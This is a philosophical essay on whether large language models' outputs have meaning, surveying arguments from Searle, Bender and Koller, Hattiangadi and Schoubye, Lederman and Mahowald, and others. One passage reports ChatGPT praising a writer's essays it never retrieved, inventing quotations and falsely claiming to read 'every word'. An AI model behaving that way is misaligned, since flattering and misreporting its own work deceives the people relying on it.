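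Learning may be a more important difference. Fred Dretske held that a state has genuine content only if it has the right history, which natural selection or learning can provide. He thought most machines lack this history, so their states are like counterfeit money, which looks perfect but comes from the wrong source. On this theory, SAM's states lack genuine content because its programmers installed everything. A trained network at least has a history of learning, though it remains unclear whether it learned about the world or only about text.

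### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller answered that question in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place.

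The octopus can handle small talk. When the other islander describes her new coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because messages about ropes and nails used to get that sort of reply. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks, the octopus cannot invent anything useful, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

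Behind the story is an argument about what a set of training data can contain. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between two sets:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intentions, which concern things outside language. Each member of M pairs an expression *e* with an intention *i* that someone uses it to convey, and to understand *e* is to recover *i*. A model trained on form alone receives many examples of *e* and none of *i*. Bender and Koller infer that its data do not carry enough information to learn which *i* goes with which *e*, or what expressions conventionally mean. They compare the model to a system trained on all the world's Java programs but never shown what any of them does when it runs. They think this system could learn to write plausible Java but not to execute it.

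The bear example no longer works as a test of behaviour, because a chat model that receives the islander's message gives sensible advice. People have written a great deal about bears, and the model can draw on that writing, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. But Bender and Koller can accept this and keep their conclusion, because on their definition good advice is only form until the islander reads it and supplies the meaning.

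The inference from "form alone" to "cannot learn meaning" is more doubtful, because the arrangement of expressions in the data depends on the world. People write about umbrellas when it rains, and about turning back when they have left something behind. Data can therefore contain a good deal of indirect evidence about things they leave out. The Othello network could track a board it had never been shown, because the board had shaped the lists of moves it was trained on.

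However, the network recovered only a structure. Its inner states would also fit a game with the same rules played with coins on a tiled floor, and nothing in the lists ties them to one set of objects rather than another. Bender and Koller can therefore fall back on the narrower claim that form alone may teach a system how things are related but not which things they are.

### Meaning as a place in a network of concepts

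Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think that anyone who makes only this narrower claim has conceded most of what matters. Their view that meaning lies largely in relations among concepts is a version of conceptual-role theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state that represents kiwis because of its connections to "bird" and "flightless". The state for "flightless" might get its content from being the negation of a state for flying. Schank's scripts belong to the same family of theories, since they define a waitress by what she does for customers, cooks and cashiers.

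Meaning probably involves more than picking out an object. "Unicorn" is meaningful although no unicorns exist, and "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning although both pick out Venus. Someone who knows that umbrellas keep off rain, fold up and are easy to leave behind knows most of what "umbrella" means, and a model can learn all of that from text. In the paragraph about Ines, these are the facts a reader needs to explain why she turned back.

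Conceptual-role theories face the difficulty that Harnad raised with his Chinese–Chinese dictionary. If every concept gets its meaning from other concepts, the whole network might have no connection to the world. A person blind from birth can learn a great deal about "red" from how others talk, but she can connect that talk to things she touches and hears. Conceptual-role theorists can reply that a large enough network of relations would fit only one subject matter, which is plausible for everyday concepts taken together, though nobody has proved it. Alternatively, they can combine their view with a causal theory, so that relations supply part of the meaning and contact with the world supplies the rest.

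### What connects a vector to an umbrella

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) look for that contact inside the trained model. A language model computes with vectors, the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens, and they ask how a vector could be about anything in the world. They complain that people conflate different kinds of grounding, such as links to perception and links to other words. Their question about vectors concerns referential grounding, the connection that makes an inner state refer to a particular thing.

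According to theories like Dretske's, a state is about umbrellas if it carries information about umbrellas and has acquired, through selection or learning, the function of carrying that information. Ordinary pretraining selects states that help predict text, whether the text is true or false. When developers train a model further on human feedback, the people giving feedback tend to prefer answers that get the facts right. Training then keeps states that track the facts because they track them, which gives the model the kind of causal history these theories require. On this account, a chat model may refer to the world even if the base model it came from mostly does not.

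One weakness of this account is that raters can only reward answers that look right to them. If they often prefer a convincing falsehood, training selects states that track their opinions. It works best where raters can check the answer, as they can with Ines's umbrella.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection, which is that Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether language models understand anything, so it is unclear what successful grounding has achieved. It would remove one obstacle by undercutting the claim that a model's words are about nothing until somebody reads them. But a petrol gauge has a needle whose function is to track petrol, and the gauge understands nothing. Likewise, even if a model's words referred to umbrellas, this would leave open whether the model can do anything intelligent with the information.

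In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) defends the more modest view that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on language and is spread across many numbers in the network. Another possibility is that words refer through the community that uses them, regardless of what happens inside the model.

### Training on images and action

Training on pictures, or on the results of actions, matters most to Bender and Koller's argument, which concerns systems trained on form alone. A photograph of an umbrella labelled "umbrella" gives the model something outside language to pair with the word. This helps determine which things the word refers to, though it doesn't supply the speaker's intention. A robot that reaches for an umbrella and misses also learns from its mistake without needing a text to describe it.

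Adding pictures does not answer Searle's argument, because a picture reaches the computer as more numbers, which the man in the room would still process without understanding them. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree with Searle, because they deny that images or a body are enough for referential grounding. An image also becomes a vector, and one can ask what makes that vector about an umbrella. But they also think that neither images nor a body is necessary, because training on human feedback can connect a model's vectors to the world without either.

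Images and action therefore strengthen the case for grounding, but the case can be made without them. They also help a model get more things right. A text-only model may correctly state that a closed umbrella fits under an arm but still predict poorly whether a particular umbrella will fit in a particular bag.

### Does understanding require consciousness?

Harnad thinks that a robot whose words were fully grounded might still lack the feeling of understanding. Searle's later work also emphasizes consciousness. In 2010 he described the Chinese Room as showing that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality", and he held that an intentional state must at least be capable of becoming conscious. The philosopher Terry Horgan agrees that the real lesson of the Chinese Room is about conscious experience.

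The view is appealing because Searle experiences something when he reads the English story that he doesn't experience when he looks at the Chinese one, and it is natural to identify that experience with understanding. If that is correct, and current language models are not conscious, then they don't understand the paragraph about Ines, however well they answer questions about it.

The man in the room is conscious the whole time. He sees the Chinese symbols and thinks about them, but none of this gives them any meaning for him. So consciousness alone does not give words meaning, and even the feeling of understanding is not enough. An English tourist who reads the Spanish word *embarazada* may be certain that it means "embarrassed", and this may feel just like getting a word right. She is wrong because Spanish speakers use the word to mean "pregnant".

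The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stranger case. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12, but you consciously experience hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If this happened regularly while your answers stayed correct, it would be odd to say that you had understood a question about 10 and 14. It seems, then, that you can have the experience of understanding a question without understanding it.

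Defenders of the consciousness requirement can accept all this and still say that experience is necessary, as long as they add that relations among concepts or causal links to the world are needed too. The examples don't refute that position, but its defenders still need to give a positive argument for it. Once those relations or links have explained why "umbrella" means umbrella, it is unclear what experience adds to the meaning. It may contribute something else that we value, such as enjoying the story or feeling sorry for Ines in the rain.

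Asking the model whether it understands doesn't help. In 2024, someone asked ChatGPT whether it understood English words, and it replied that it did. When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it said yes and added that it lacked genuine comprehension. Both replies resemble things people had already written about computers, so neither is good evidence of what the system does or doesn't experience.

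## A poem left in the sand by waves

Searle allowed that the answers from his room meant something to people who read Chinese. On a stricter view, they would mean nothing unless somebody had meant something by them. If that view is right, a chat model's answer "To fetch her umbrella" has a weaker claim to meaning than the same line in the printed study guide, because the guide had an author.

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels gave this view its best-known illustration in their 1982 essay "Against Theory". In their example, you are walking along a beach and find the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. As you read it, a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza.

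Lisa Siraganian's *Against Theory, now with bots!* describes the two kinds of explanation that Knapp and Michaels allow for the poem. One is that an agent with intentions, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, wrote it. The other is that erosion and percolation produced the marks, in which case Knapp and Michaels say they are only "accidental likenesses of language".

Wordsworth's poem never names its "she," and readers have long argued about who she was. They are arguing about whom Wordsworth had in mind when he wrote the lines, so if erosion made the lines instead, the readers have nothing to be right or wrong about.

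Knapp and Michaels argued against critics who hoped a general theory would tell them how to interpret texts, either by recovering the author's intention or by doing without it. Their central claim, quoted in Katz's *Presence in Language Learning Models* (2023), is that "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning". If so, a critic cannot use the intention as a guide to the meaning, or set the intention aside and keep the meaning.

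Knapp and Michaels also considered whether computers can speak. They thought the beach example had already shown that language without intention is impossible, so "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions". They regarded this as an empirical question. Siraganian agrees, and thinks the answer still seems to be no.

The example is persuasive partly because the poem is so unlikely. Nothing about the sea explains why it left English verse, and the next wave will almost certainly leave ripples. A language model writes English because it learned from a large amount of human writing, and its answers change with the question. Knapp and Michaels offer two explanations for the poem, an agent or an accident, but a model's sentence is not an accident, whether or not the model is an agent. Someone could therefore agree with them about the waves and still think that the model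 writes real words.

### From the beach to Siri

Siraganian argues against a legal proposal in Ronald Collins and David Skover's book *Robotica* (2018). It proposes that the free speech clause of the US Constitution should protect the output of programs like Siri, even if Siri intends nothing. Collins and Skover borrow from literary critics who held that readers give a text its meaning. In their version of the beach example, a walker finds a peace symbol in the sand at a time of political unrest. They think it is irrelevant that the tides made the symbol, because it means something to the person who sees it.

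Siraganian replies that people can mistake an accident for a sign, or the reverse, without changing what the marks are. She cites the critic Stanley Fish, who imagines a rock that seems to have the word "help" carved into it. Fish says that once you learn erosion made the marks, you lose all interest in interpreting them. A hiker who learned this would stop looking for a person in trouble.

The hiker has lost the evidence that somebody needs help, but it is less clear that the marks have stopped being a word. Toril Moi, another critic, says that we recognise the words on the beach as words straight away, and asks how she is supposed to go back to seeing them as mere marks. Siraganian answers that if Moi is reading them, she has already taken them to be intended. That doesn't seem to follow, since the hiker can read "help" on the rock while being sure that nobody wrote it. It matters little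 whether we call the marks on the rock a word, but the same question matters more for a chat model, because people act on what its sentences appear to mean.

### Critics who do without the author

Many literary scholars had rejected the appeal to intention long before 1982. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in 1946 that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026), in *The question of AI authorship*, ask whether people could learn to read machine-generated texts without appealing to an author's intention. But Wimsatt and Beardsley were discussing how to judge works that people had written, so a reader can ignore a poet's intention when judging a poem and still think that a poem needs an author.

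Duman and colleagues find more support in the work of the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who described language as a system of signs in which each sign gets its meaning from its differences from the others. "Drizzle", for example, gets its meaning partly because English also has "rain" and "downpour". Duman and colleagues suggest that a model can learn such relations from text, and that a text's origin matters less if its meaning lies in these relations. They also discuss Umberto Eco's idea that each reader completes a work in a new way, and argue that machine-generated writing may fit this idea even better than human writing does.

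In 2023 the journal *Critical Inquiry* returned to Knapp and Michaels's essay with an online forum on language models, *Again Theory*, to which Siraganian also contributed. Another contribution, *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (Underwood, 2023), argues that language models vindicate the twentieth-century theorists who treated meaning as collective, because developers got good results by imitating a huge body of writing rather than any individual mind. But Underwood also sees a difficulty in dispensing with authors altogether. Models work better when developers train them to distinguish their own words from the user's, so even a language model seems to need some notion of who is speaking.

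This success is good evidence that the shared patterns of a language are enough to produce apt sentences. It is weaker evidence about what makes them meaningful, because someone who thinks meaning requires intention could have expected equally apt sentences and considered them meaningless. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, warns that a model's calculation of meaning has a fundamentally different place in our world from human language, although the two can look alike.

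Other critics find meaning in history. In *What if?*, a reply to an essay that Michaels published in December 2025, Bewes accepts that intentions contribute to a work's meaning but denies that they determine it. His example is *Playing in the Dark*, in which Toni Morrison finds the long history of African Americans in works by Edgar Allan Poe, Willa Cather and Ernest Hemingway, whatever those authors intended. This is a good objection to the claim that meaning and intention are identical, but it does not show that a text can have meaning with no intention behind it, because Poe, Cather and Hemingway did intend to write what they wrote. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) goes further and argues that when a machine writes a text, the author's intention may be gone but "everything else remains" for a critic to study.

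Katz gives an example closer to chat models, in which a student imitates what she thinks academic prose sounds like so that she can finish an essay assignment and get a satisfactory grade. Her teacher may be able to explain exactly what she was doing in each paragraph, but she might not recognise the explanation as what she intended. A chat model that has learned to write what human raters reward is in some ways like this student. The comparison is limited, because everyone agrees that the student meant to write an essay.

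### "A bat is stuck in the window"

The literary debate leaves it unclear why a sentence should need an intention behind it. The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a detailed reason. Their argument has two premises:

1. A language model's output has a literal meaning only if the model has intentions of certain kinds.
2. Language models do not have intentions of those kinds.
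3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine a woman called Sita saying "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. What Sita said seems to depend on which word she intended.

Suppose Sita sees something in the window and thinks it is an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally assumes she means that, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention outweighs even the most natural interpretation. They add that if Sita could not tell which kind of bat it was, it would be very strange for her to say the sentence at all. She could still report that someone else had said it, but then the original speaker's intention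 would settle the meaning, and Sita might not know what she had reported.

The same problem affects sentences without ambiguous nouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the comparison is with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model produces such a sentence without intending any of these interpretations, nothing makes one of them the correct one.

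Many sentences, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", do not seem to leave anything open in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend their argument to these sentences too. They argue that sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and get their meaning from the conventions of a community. Those conventions are arbitrary, so any word could have meant something else, and there are infinitely many possible languages in which it does. People can communicate only if they settle on the same interpretation, so something has to determine which conventions apply on a given occasion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the speaker's intention does this. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may mean footwear, as a Canadian would, or the luggage space of a car, as a British speaker might. Every word is ambiguous in this way once we consider all the languages it might belong to.

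They do not think speakers can mean whatever they like. Sita cannot use "boot" to mean part of a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her. They also do not think speakers consciously choose a language before each sentence. The intentions they have in mind are implicit, and a child can have them without having the concept of meaning.

The case for the first premise is weakest where it moves from "bat" to every word. Something must make a sentence English rather than one of the infinitely many alternatives, but it need not be an intention that accompanies each use. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, takes up the philosopher Emma Borg's point that even if people's intentions were necessary to establish a convention, it doesn't follow that everyone who later uses the word must have the same intentions.

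Slips of the tongue also count against the first premise. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who wants to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat". She has produced the word "bat", although she did not intend to. Stone and Stojnić think that a word's identity depends on the process that selected it and the history that connects it to earlier uses. They agree that a wave does not write words, because no such process or history lies behind its marks.

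Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the speaker still intended to speak English and to mention a piece of sports equipment. Slips like hers happen while people are trying to communicate. They show that a speaker can say a word without intending to use it, which is a real difficulty for the bat argument. But they do not show that a system with no intentions at all could produce meaningful sentences.

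### Borrowing a name from other people

People can refer to Shakespeare without having met him, even if they know almost nothing about him. Saul Kripke explained this with a chain of communication. Someone gives a person a name, others learn the name and pass it on, and later speakers refer to that person because their use of the name traces back to the naming. This is part of a wider view called externalism, which holds that the meaning of our words depends partly on facts outside our heads.

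Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply the idea to language models. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she tells her teacher this, she says something false about Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. She must therefore have referred to Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a speaker can refer to Peano just by belonging to a community that uses his name. They argue that a model can do so too, because its training text consists of words with a history of use, not bare shapes.

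This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model cannot refer to Peano because it has never had contact with him, since Lucy hasn't either. Grindrod develops the point with the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can recognise the name's bearer and add new information from their own dealings with him, whereas consumers depend on information that others have passed on. Everyone today is only a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. They would then depend on people to keep words connected to the world, but they would still be using the words meaningfully.

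Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke himself thought you borrow a name's reference only if you intend to use the name as the person you heard it from did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you got the name from other people, but you are not using it to refer to the emperor.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this. They say any such intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. They admit they have no clear argument that models have it, but see no clear argument that models could not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to speak as others do would not settle which kind of bat is in the window. They also think Lucy has something a model lacks, a concept of Peano that she acquired from the website and that explains why she later uses his name. If she called an aardvark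 Peano, she would have a second concept, which would explain her remarks about the animal.

They raise a similar problem about the name Muhammad, which millions of people share. If a model has only one vector for the name, and a famous boxer is the main source of the information connected with it, then the model's use of the name might refer to the boxer even when it is giving another Muhammad his credit score. They are criticizing an earlier proposal by Cappelen and Dever that a system's name refers to the dominant source of the information connected with it.

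The aardvark example shows that something has to distinguish continuing an old use from starting a new one. In Lucy's case, two concepts do this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has anything similar, because it encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But that is true only of the token's initial vector. Grindrod explains, as do Stone and Stojnić, that attention then changes the vector to suit the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about baseball. The same mechanism could distinguish the boxer from the bank customer.

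Different vectors for different senses remove one of the main reasons for thinking that the meaning of a model's "bat" is always undecided, though the vectors are not yet intentions. Grindrod also mentions the possibility that later conversation can determine what an earlier word referred to. If the model goes on to describe the bat's wings, that might be enough to make "bat" refer to the animal.

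### Learning from meaningless sentences

People learn things from chat models every day, which would be surprising if the models' sentences meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with an example adapted from Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita sees the trail and automatically thinks of an animal, or perhaps a baseball bat. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, though if asked, she would agree that the trail has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she attributes to it "ersatz meaning".

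Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we treat a chat model's answers in the same way as the poem. When somebody asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and likely to teach the user something. In their view, this is only the more useful interpretation. A user who thought the answer was about sports equipment would end up with a silly belief but would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say the answer is not testimony, because the model has not asserted anything, and they leave open exactly how the user comes to know that bats can fly.

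It is also hard to criticise a chatbot without assuming that its sentences mean something. Stone and Stojnić describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but it praised her work, quoted lines she had never written and, when she became suspicious, replied that it was reading "every word". Guinzburg complained that ChatGPT's statements were false, and a meaningless string of letters cannot be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the statements were false on their ersatz meaning. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome, and worry that they would also turn much of what people say into an illusion of meaning.

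Ersatz meaning explains why a model's answer seems meaningful, but it does much less to explain why the answer is so often true. Sita could not learn zoology from ants, however cooperatively she interpreted their trails. A user can learn it from a chat model, but only by reading "bat", "mammal" and "fly" as English speakers use them. So the model's choice of words must be reliably connected to their ordinary English meanings and to the facts about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and compare the model to a thermometer, which also gives us knowledge without intending to. But a thermometer does not write English sentences. If a text's words come from English usage, and people learn facts from it by reading it as English, we have little reason left to deny that it means what it appears to mean.

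### The premise that models have no intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is that models lack the necessary intentions. Their conclusion depends on this premise, so it cannot be evidence for the premise. It is therefore circular to argue that a chat model's sentences are meaningless and infer from this that no mind produced them.

They do give separate reasons for the premise. One is that developers train models to predict tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. Millière and Buckner criticise this inference from the training objective as a fallacy. Another is that the same kind of network can learn to process images or proteins, and cannot identify which kind of data it is processing. But a network trained on proteins has different weights from one trained on English, and what the first can do tells us little about the second.

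Their point about randomness is better. A model picks each token partly by chance, so it may answer "yes" to a question one time and "no" the next. It is then hard to believe that it intended to convey either. But when the answers differ only in wording, as with "To fetch her umbrella" and "She had left her umbrella behind", chance has changed the words but not the content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita's freedom to choose her words in the same way.

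Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, although they think chatbots produce meaningful sentences. They point out that a chat model's further training rewards particular texts but is not guaranteed to consistently favour texts with a particular content. On the demanding account they have in mind, a speaker must intend her audience to recognise her intention, and a model could easily fail to meet that condition.

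Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument uses a much less demanding notion of intention. On their account, a system has implicit beliefs about something if it contains internal units that correspond to the parts of that thing and vary with them. An implicit intention is a connection from such representations to behaviour. The Othello network seems to nearly meet both conditions, since its internal states tracked the board and affected the moves it predicted, although it wasn't trying to communicate anything. Experiments on a chat model's internal activity would be needed to find out whether it has states that represent bats and whether those states explain what it writes about bats. If it does, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise no longer gives them a reason to call its sentences meaningless.

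## New names: is a model like a library or a librarian?

A chat model's sentences could mean something even if the model means nothing by them, as with the sentences in a book. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that language models belong with libraries and printing presses, as cultural technologies that pass on what people have already thought and written. If she is right, the model's line "To fetch her umbrella" gets its meaning from human minds, and we don't need to suppose that the model has a mind too.

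### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also compares models with markets and bureaucracies. A price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, and people can use it without understanding the economy. A model sums up an enormous body of writing and lets people rework it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

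Farrell and colleagues argue that using a chatbot feels like talking to somebody because people find large systems hard to think about and tend to turn them into characters. They call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

People can perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. If they couldn't, a cultural technology would have nothing to pass on. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not have these abilities, but they thought the systems of early 2025 were very far from having them. Progress since then has made that judgement harder to defend. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) still reject, as a category error, the idea that large models are becoming agents with their own motives.

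But passing on culture doesn't rule out having a mind. Librarians also help people find and use what others have written, and they have beliefs and intentions. Showing that a model is more like a library than a librarian takes a further argument.

### How a photocopy gets its meaning

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop Gopnik's view into bibliotechnism by adding that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and they begin by defending this position. If models have no intentions, any meaning in their text must depend on what people meant by other texts, so a bibliotechnist has to explain how the model's text gets its meaning from those texts.

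Suppose a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564." The name as she writes it has what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, because an agent produced it directly. The same name in a printed copy of her book has derivative meaning. It refers to Shakespeare because a chain of causes connects it to what she wrote. Nobody has to supervise the copying. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier and sets it off, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

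The writer Ted Chiang has compared prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling what comes next. But most sentences that models write are not in the library, so they can't have been copied whole from it. Lederman and Mahowald address this difficulty by considering a series of simpler programs.

One program picks single words at random from a large body of human writing and copies them out in a row. Each word has derivative meaning, just as it would on a photocopy, but the result is nearly always gibberish. Suppose that "was" and "in" each make up one word in a hundred of the source text, while "Shakespeare", "born" and "1564" each make up one in a hundred thousand. The chance that five draws give the biographer's sentence is

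(1/100)² × (1/100,000)³ = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁻¹⁹

If a program that chooses each word independently happened to produce a sentence, Lederman and Mahowald judge that the words would have meanings but the sentence would have none, like one shaped in sand by the wind, because nothing in the process connects the words. A program that chooses each word by looking at the one before it does slightly better. It might write "Shakespeare wrote plays", but it would choose "plays" only because of "wrote". Lederman and Mahowald think its longer sentences are probably still meaningless. At the other extreme, a program that looks back over a thousand words will keep copying whatever text it has started, like a photocopier.

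Another program replaces each name in a human-written sentence with a different one, chosen at random from its stock. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might write "Plato was born in 1564." This sentence is false, so it must mean something, though perhaps nobody had thought of it before. Its words come from different places, but Lederman and Mahowald think they form a meaningful whole because the program reliably keeps the grammatical structure of the original.

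They call this causal sensitivity and give a rough test for it. A process is sensitive to a feature of its input if its output reliably has that feature when the input has it and lacks it when the input lacks it. For language models, sensitivity to grammar would not be enough, because a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense, as in their example, "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail."

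They propose intelligibility instead. A string is intelligible in English if somebody could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models learn from intelligible text and overwhelmingly write intelligible text, but would write gibberish if trained on it. The words in a model's new sentence would then inherit their meanings from earlier inscriptions, and the sentence as a whole would be intelligible because the training text was. An intelligible sentence can still be false, such as a model's statement that Shakespeare was born in 2023.

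### Does the model preserve meaning or only patterns?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but only because a photocopier preserves the meaning of the original. A person who copied out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* carelessly enough might not preserve its meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models preserve meaning, partly because models process tokens, which often don't coincide with words or with meaningful parts of words. That is not a strong objection, since a photocopier processes patches of light and dark, which don't coincide with words either. Lederman and Mahowald point out that preserving meaning depends on whether the low-level process reliably keeps the right high-level features.

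Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. Imagine a language, English\*, that has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. If its speakers had produced the same strings of words as we have, a model trained on those strings would have the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. So the model seems to be sensitive to the patterns in the text and not to what anyone understands by it.

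But a photocopier would fail this test too. It makes the same marks from a page of English\* as from an identical page of English. The copies differ in meaning only because the originals do, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a copy does mean something. A bibliotechnist can likewise say that the model writes English because its training text was English, and would have written English\* if that text had been English\*. Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression has any connection to the world. The model would learn to continue the text very well, but on Lederman and Mahowald's account its output would mean nothing, because there would be no meaning for it to inherit.

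A model's new sentence still differs from a photocopy. A copy of *Silent Spring* preserves what Carson wanted to tell her readers. The model's sentence "Plato was born in 1564" has a meaning in English, but nobody wanted to tell anyone that. The defence therefore shows that the model's sentences mean what their words mean in English, but not that they carry anyone's message. The line in the study guide has both a meaning in English and a message, because its author meant it as an answer about Ines.

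### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have defended. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person and describe that person under an unrelated, made-up name, using only true facts. They told it never to reveal who the person was, because they would try to guess. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, took part in the French Revolution and the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction.

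The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if GPT-4 really made it up, GPT-4 cannot have copied the reference from its training data, because no text there used the name for him. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. The parts did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald did not report a trial of this, but they cite evidence that models can do such things.

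Other accounts that do without the model's intentions have the same problem. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, argues that human utterances get meaning both from what speakers intend and from the language they use, while a model's output gets it only from the language. Grindrod uses Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a word has a function because speakers and hearers have kept reproducing it to their mutual benefit. The word can have that function in a particular use whatever its user has in mind. Both accounts work well for "umbrella" but have trouble with "Marion Starlight", because English has no established use of that name for Robespierre and nobody had reproduced it before GPT-4 wrote it.

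### Who could have given the name its reference?

A bibliotechnist can look for the missing intention in the people around the model. The candidates Lederman and Mahowald consider are the raters who gave feedback in training, the model's designers, the user who wrote the prompt, and the reader.

In Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, feedback training connects a model's internal states to the world, so the raters would play an important part. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training also write text that seems meaningful, and they suspect that such models could invent names well enough too. Grindrod adds that feedback training is too marginal to determine whether a model's text has meaning, since models owe most of their abilities to earlier training. That argument has weakened because developers now rely more on later training. But none of the raters is likely to have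 seen the name "Marion Starlight", so they can hardly have determined whom it refers to.

The designers' intentions look like a more promising source of reference. A very precise thermometer may show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the reading still refers to that temperature because the thermometer's maker intended its readings to work that way. Wheeler (2025) applies this idea to chatbots in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, published in the online journal nonsite. Wheeler and his son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account that receives automatic messages from a bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, yet each message refers to one of them because of the general purposes that the bank and its customers share. In the same way, Wheeler argues, ChatGPT's answers can be true or false because its designers meant it to give true and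 relevant answers, and succeeded. If an identical program arose by accident, its answers would not be true or false.

Wheeler doesn't think ChatGPT borrows the reference of names from the people whose posts it learned from. He thinks it uses those posts only as data about sequences of words, as someone might count how often philosophers write "and" without caring what Kant meant. He relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of itself, which are weak evidence. But he also proposes that ChatGPT treats a name more or less as a bundle of descriptions, and this suits new names rather well, because "Marion Starlight" comes with only a bundle of descriptions.

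Lederman and Mahowald reply to this kind of theory by imagining two teams that build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to make a chatbot. They say it would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. Wheeler could accept this, since he already thinks that two identical programs can differ in this way. The more serious difficulty is that a general purpose, such as making a chatbot, does not determine which person a name refers to. Wheeler filled in the form that connected one "Samuel" to one customer, and a thermometer's maker marks a scale on it. Nobody at OpenAI connected "Marion Starlight" to anyone. The descriptions would have to do that, and they leave some doubt, because Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with Robespierre.

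The user who wrote the prompt may have intended the name, whatever it turned out to be, to refer to the person the surrounding text describes best. Against this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine feeding a model random strings of words until one happens to match their prompt. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything. Not everyone will agree, since by Lederman and Mahowald's own standard the random prompt would be meaningless. And the user's intention might explain the reference in the real conversation even if it couldn't in the imaginary one.

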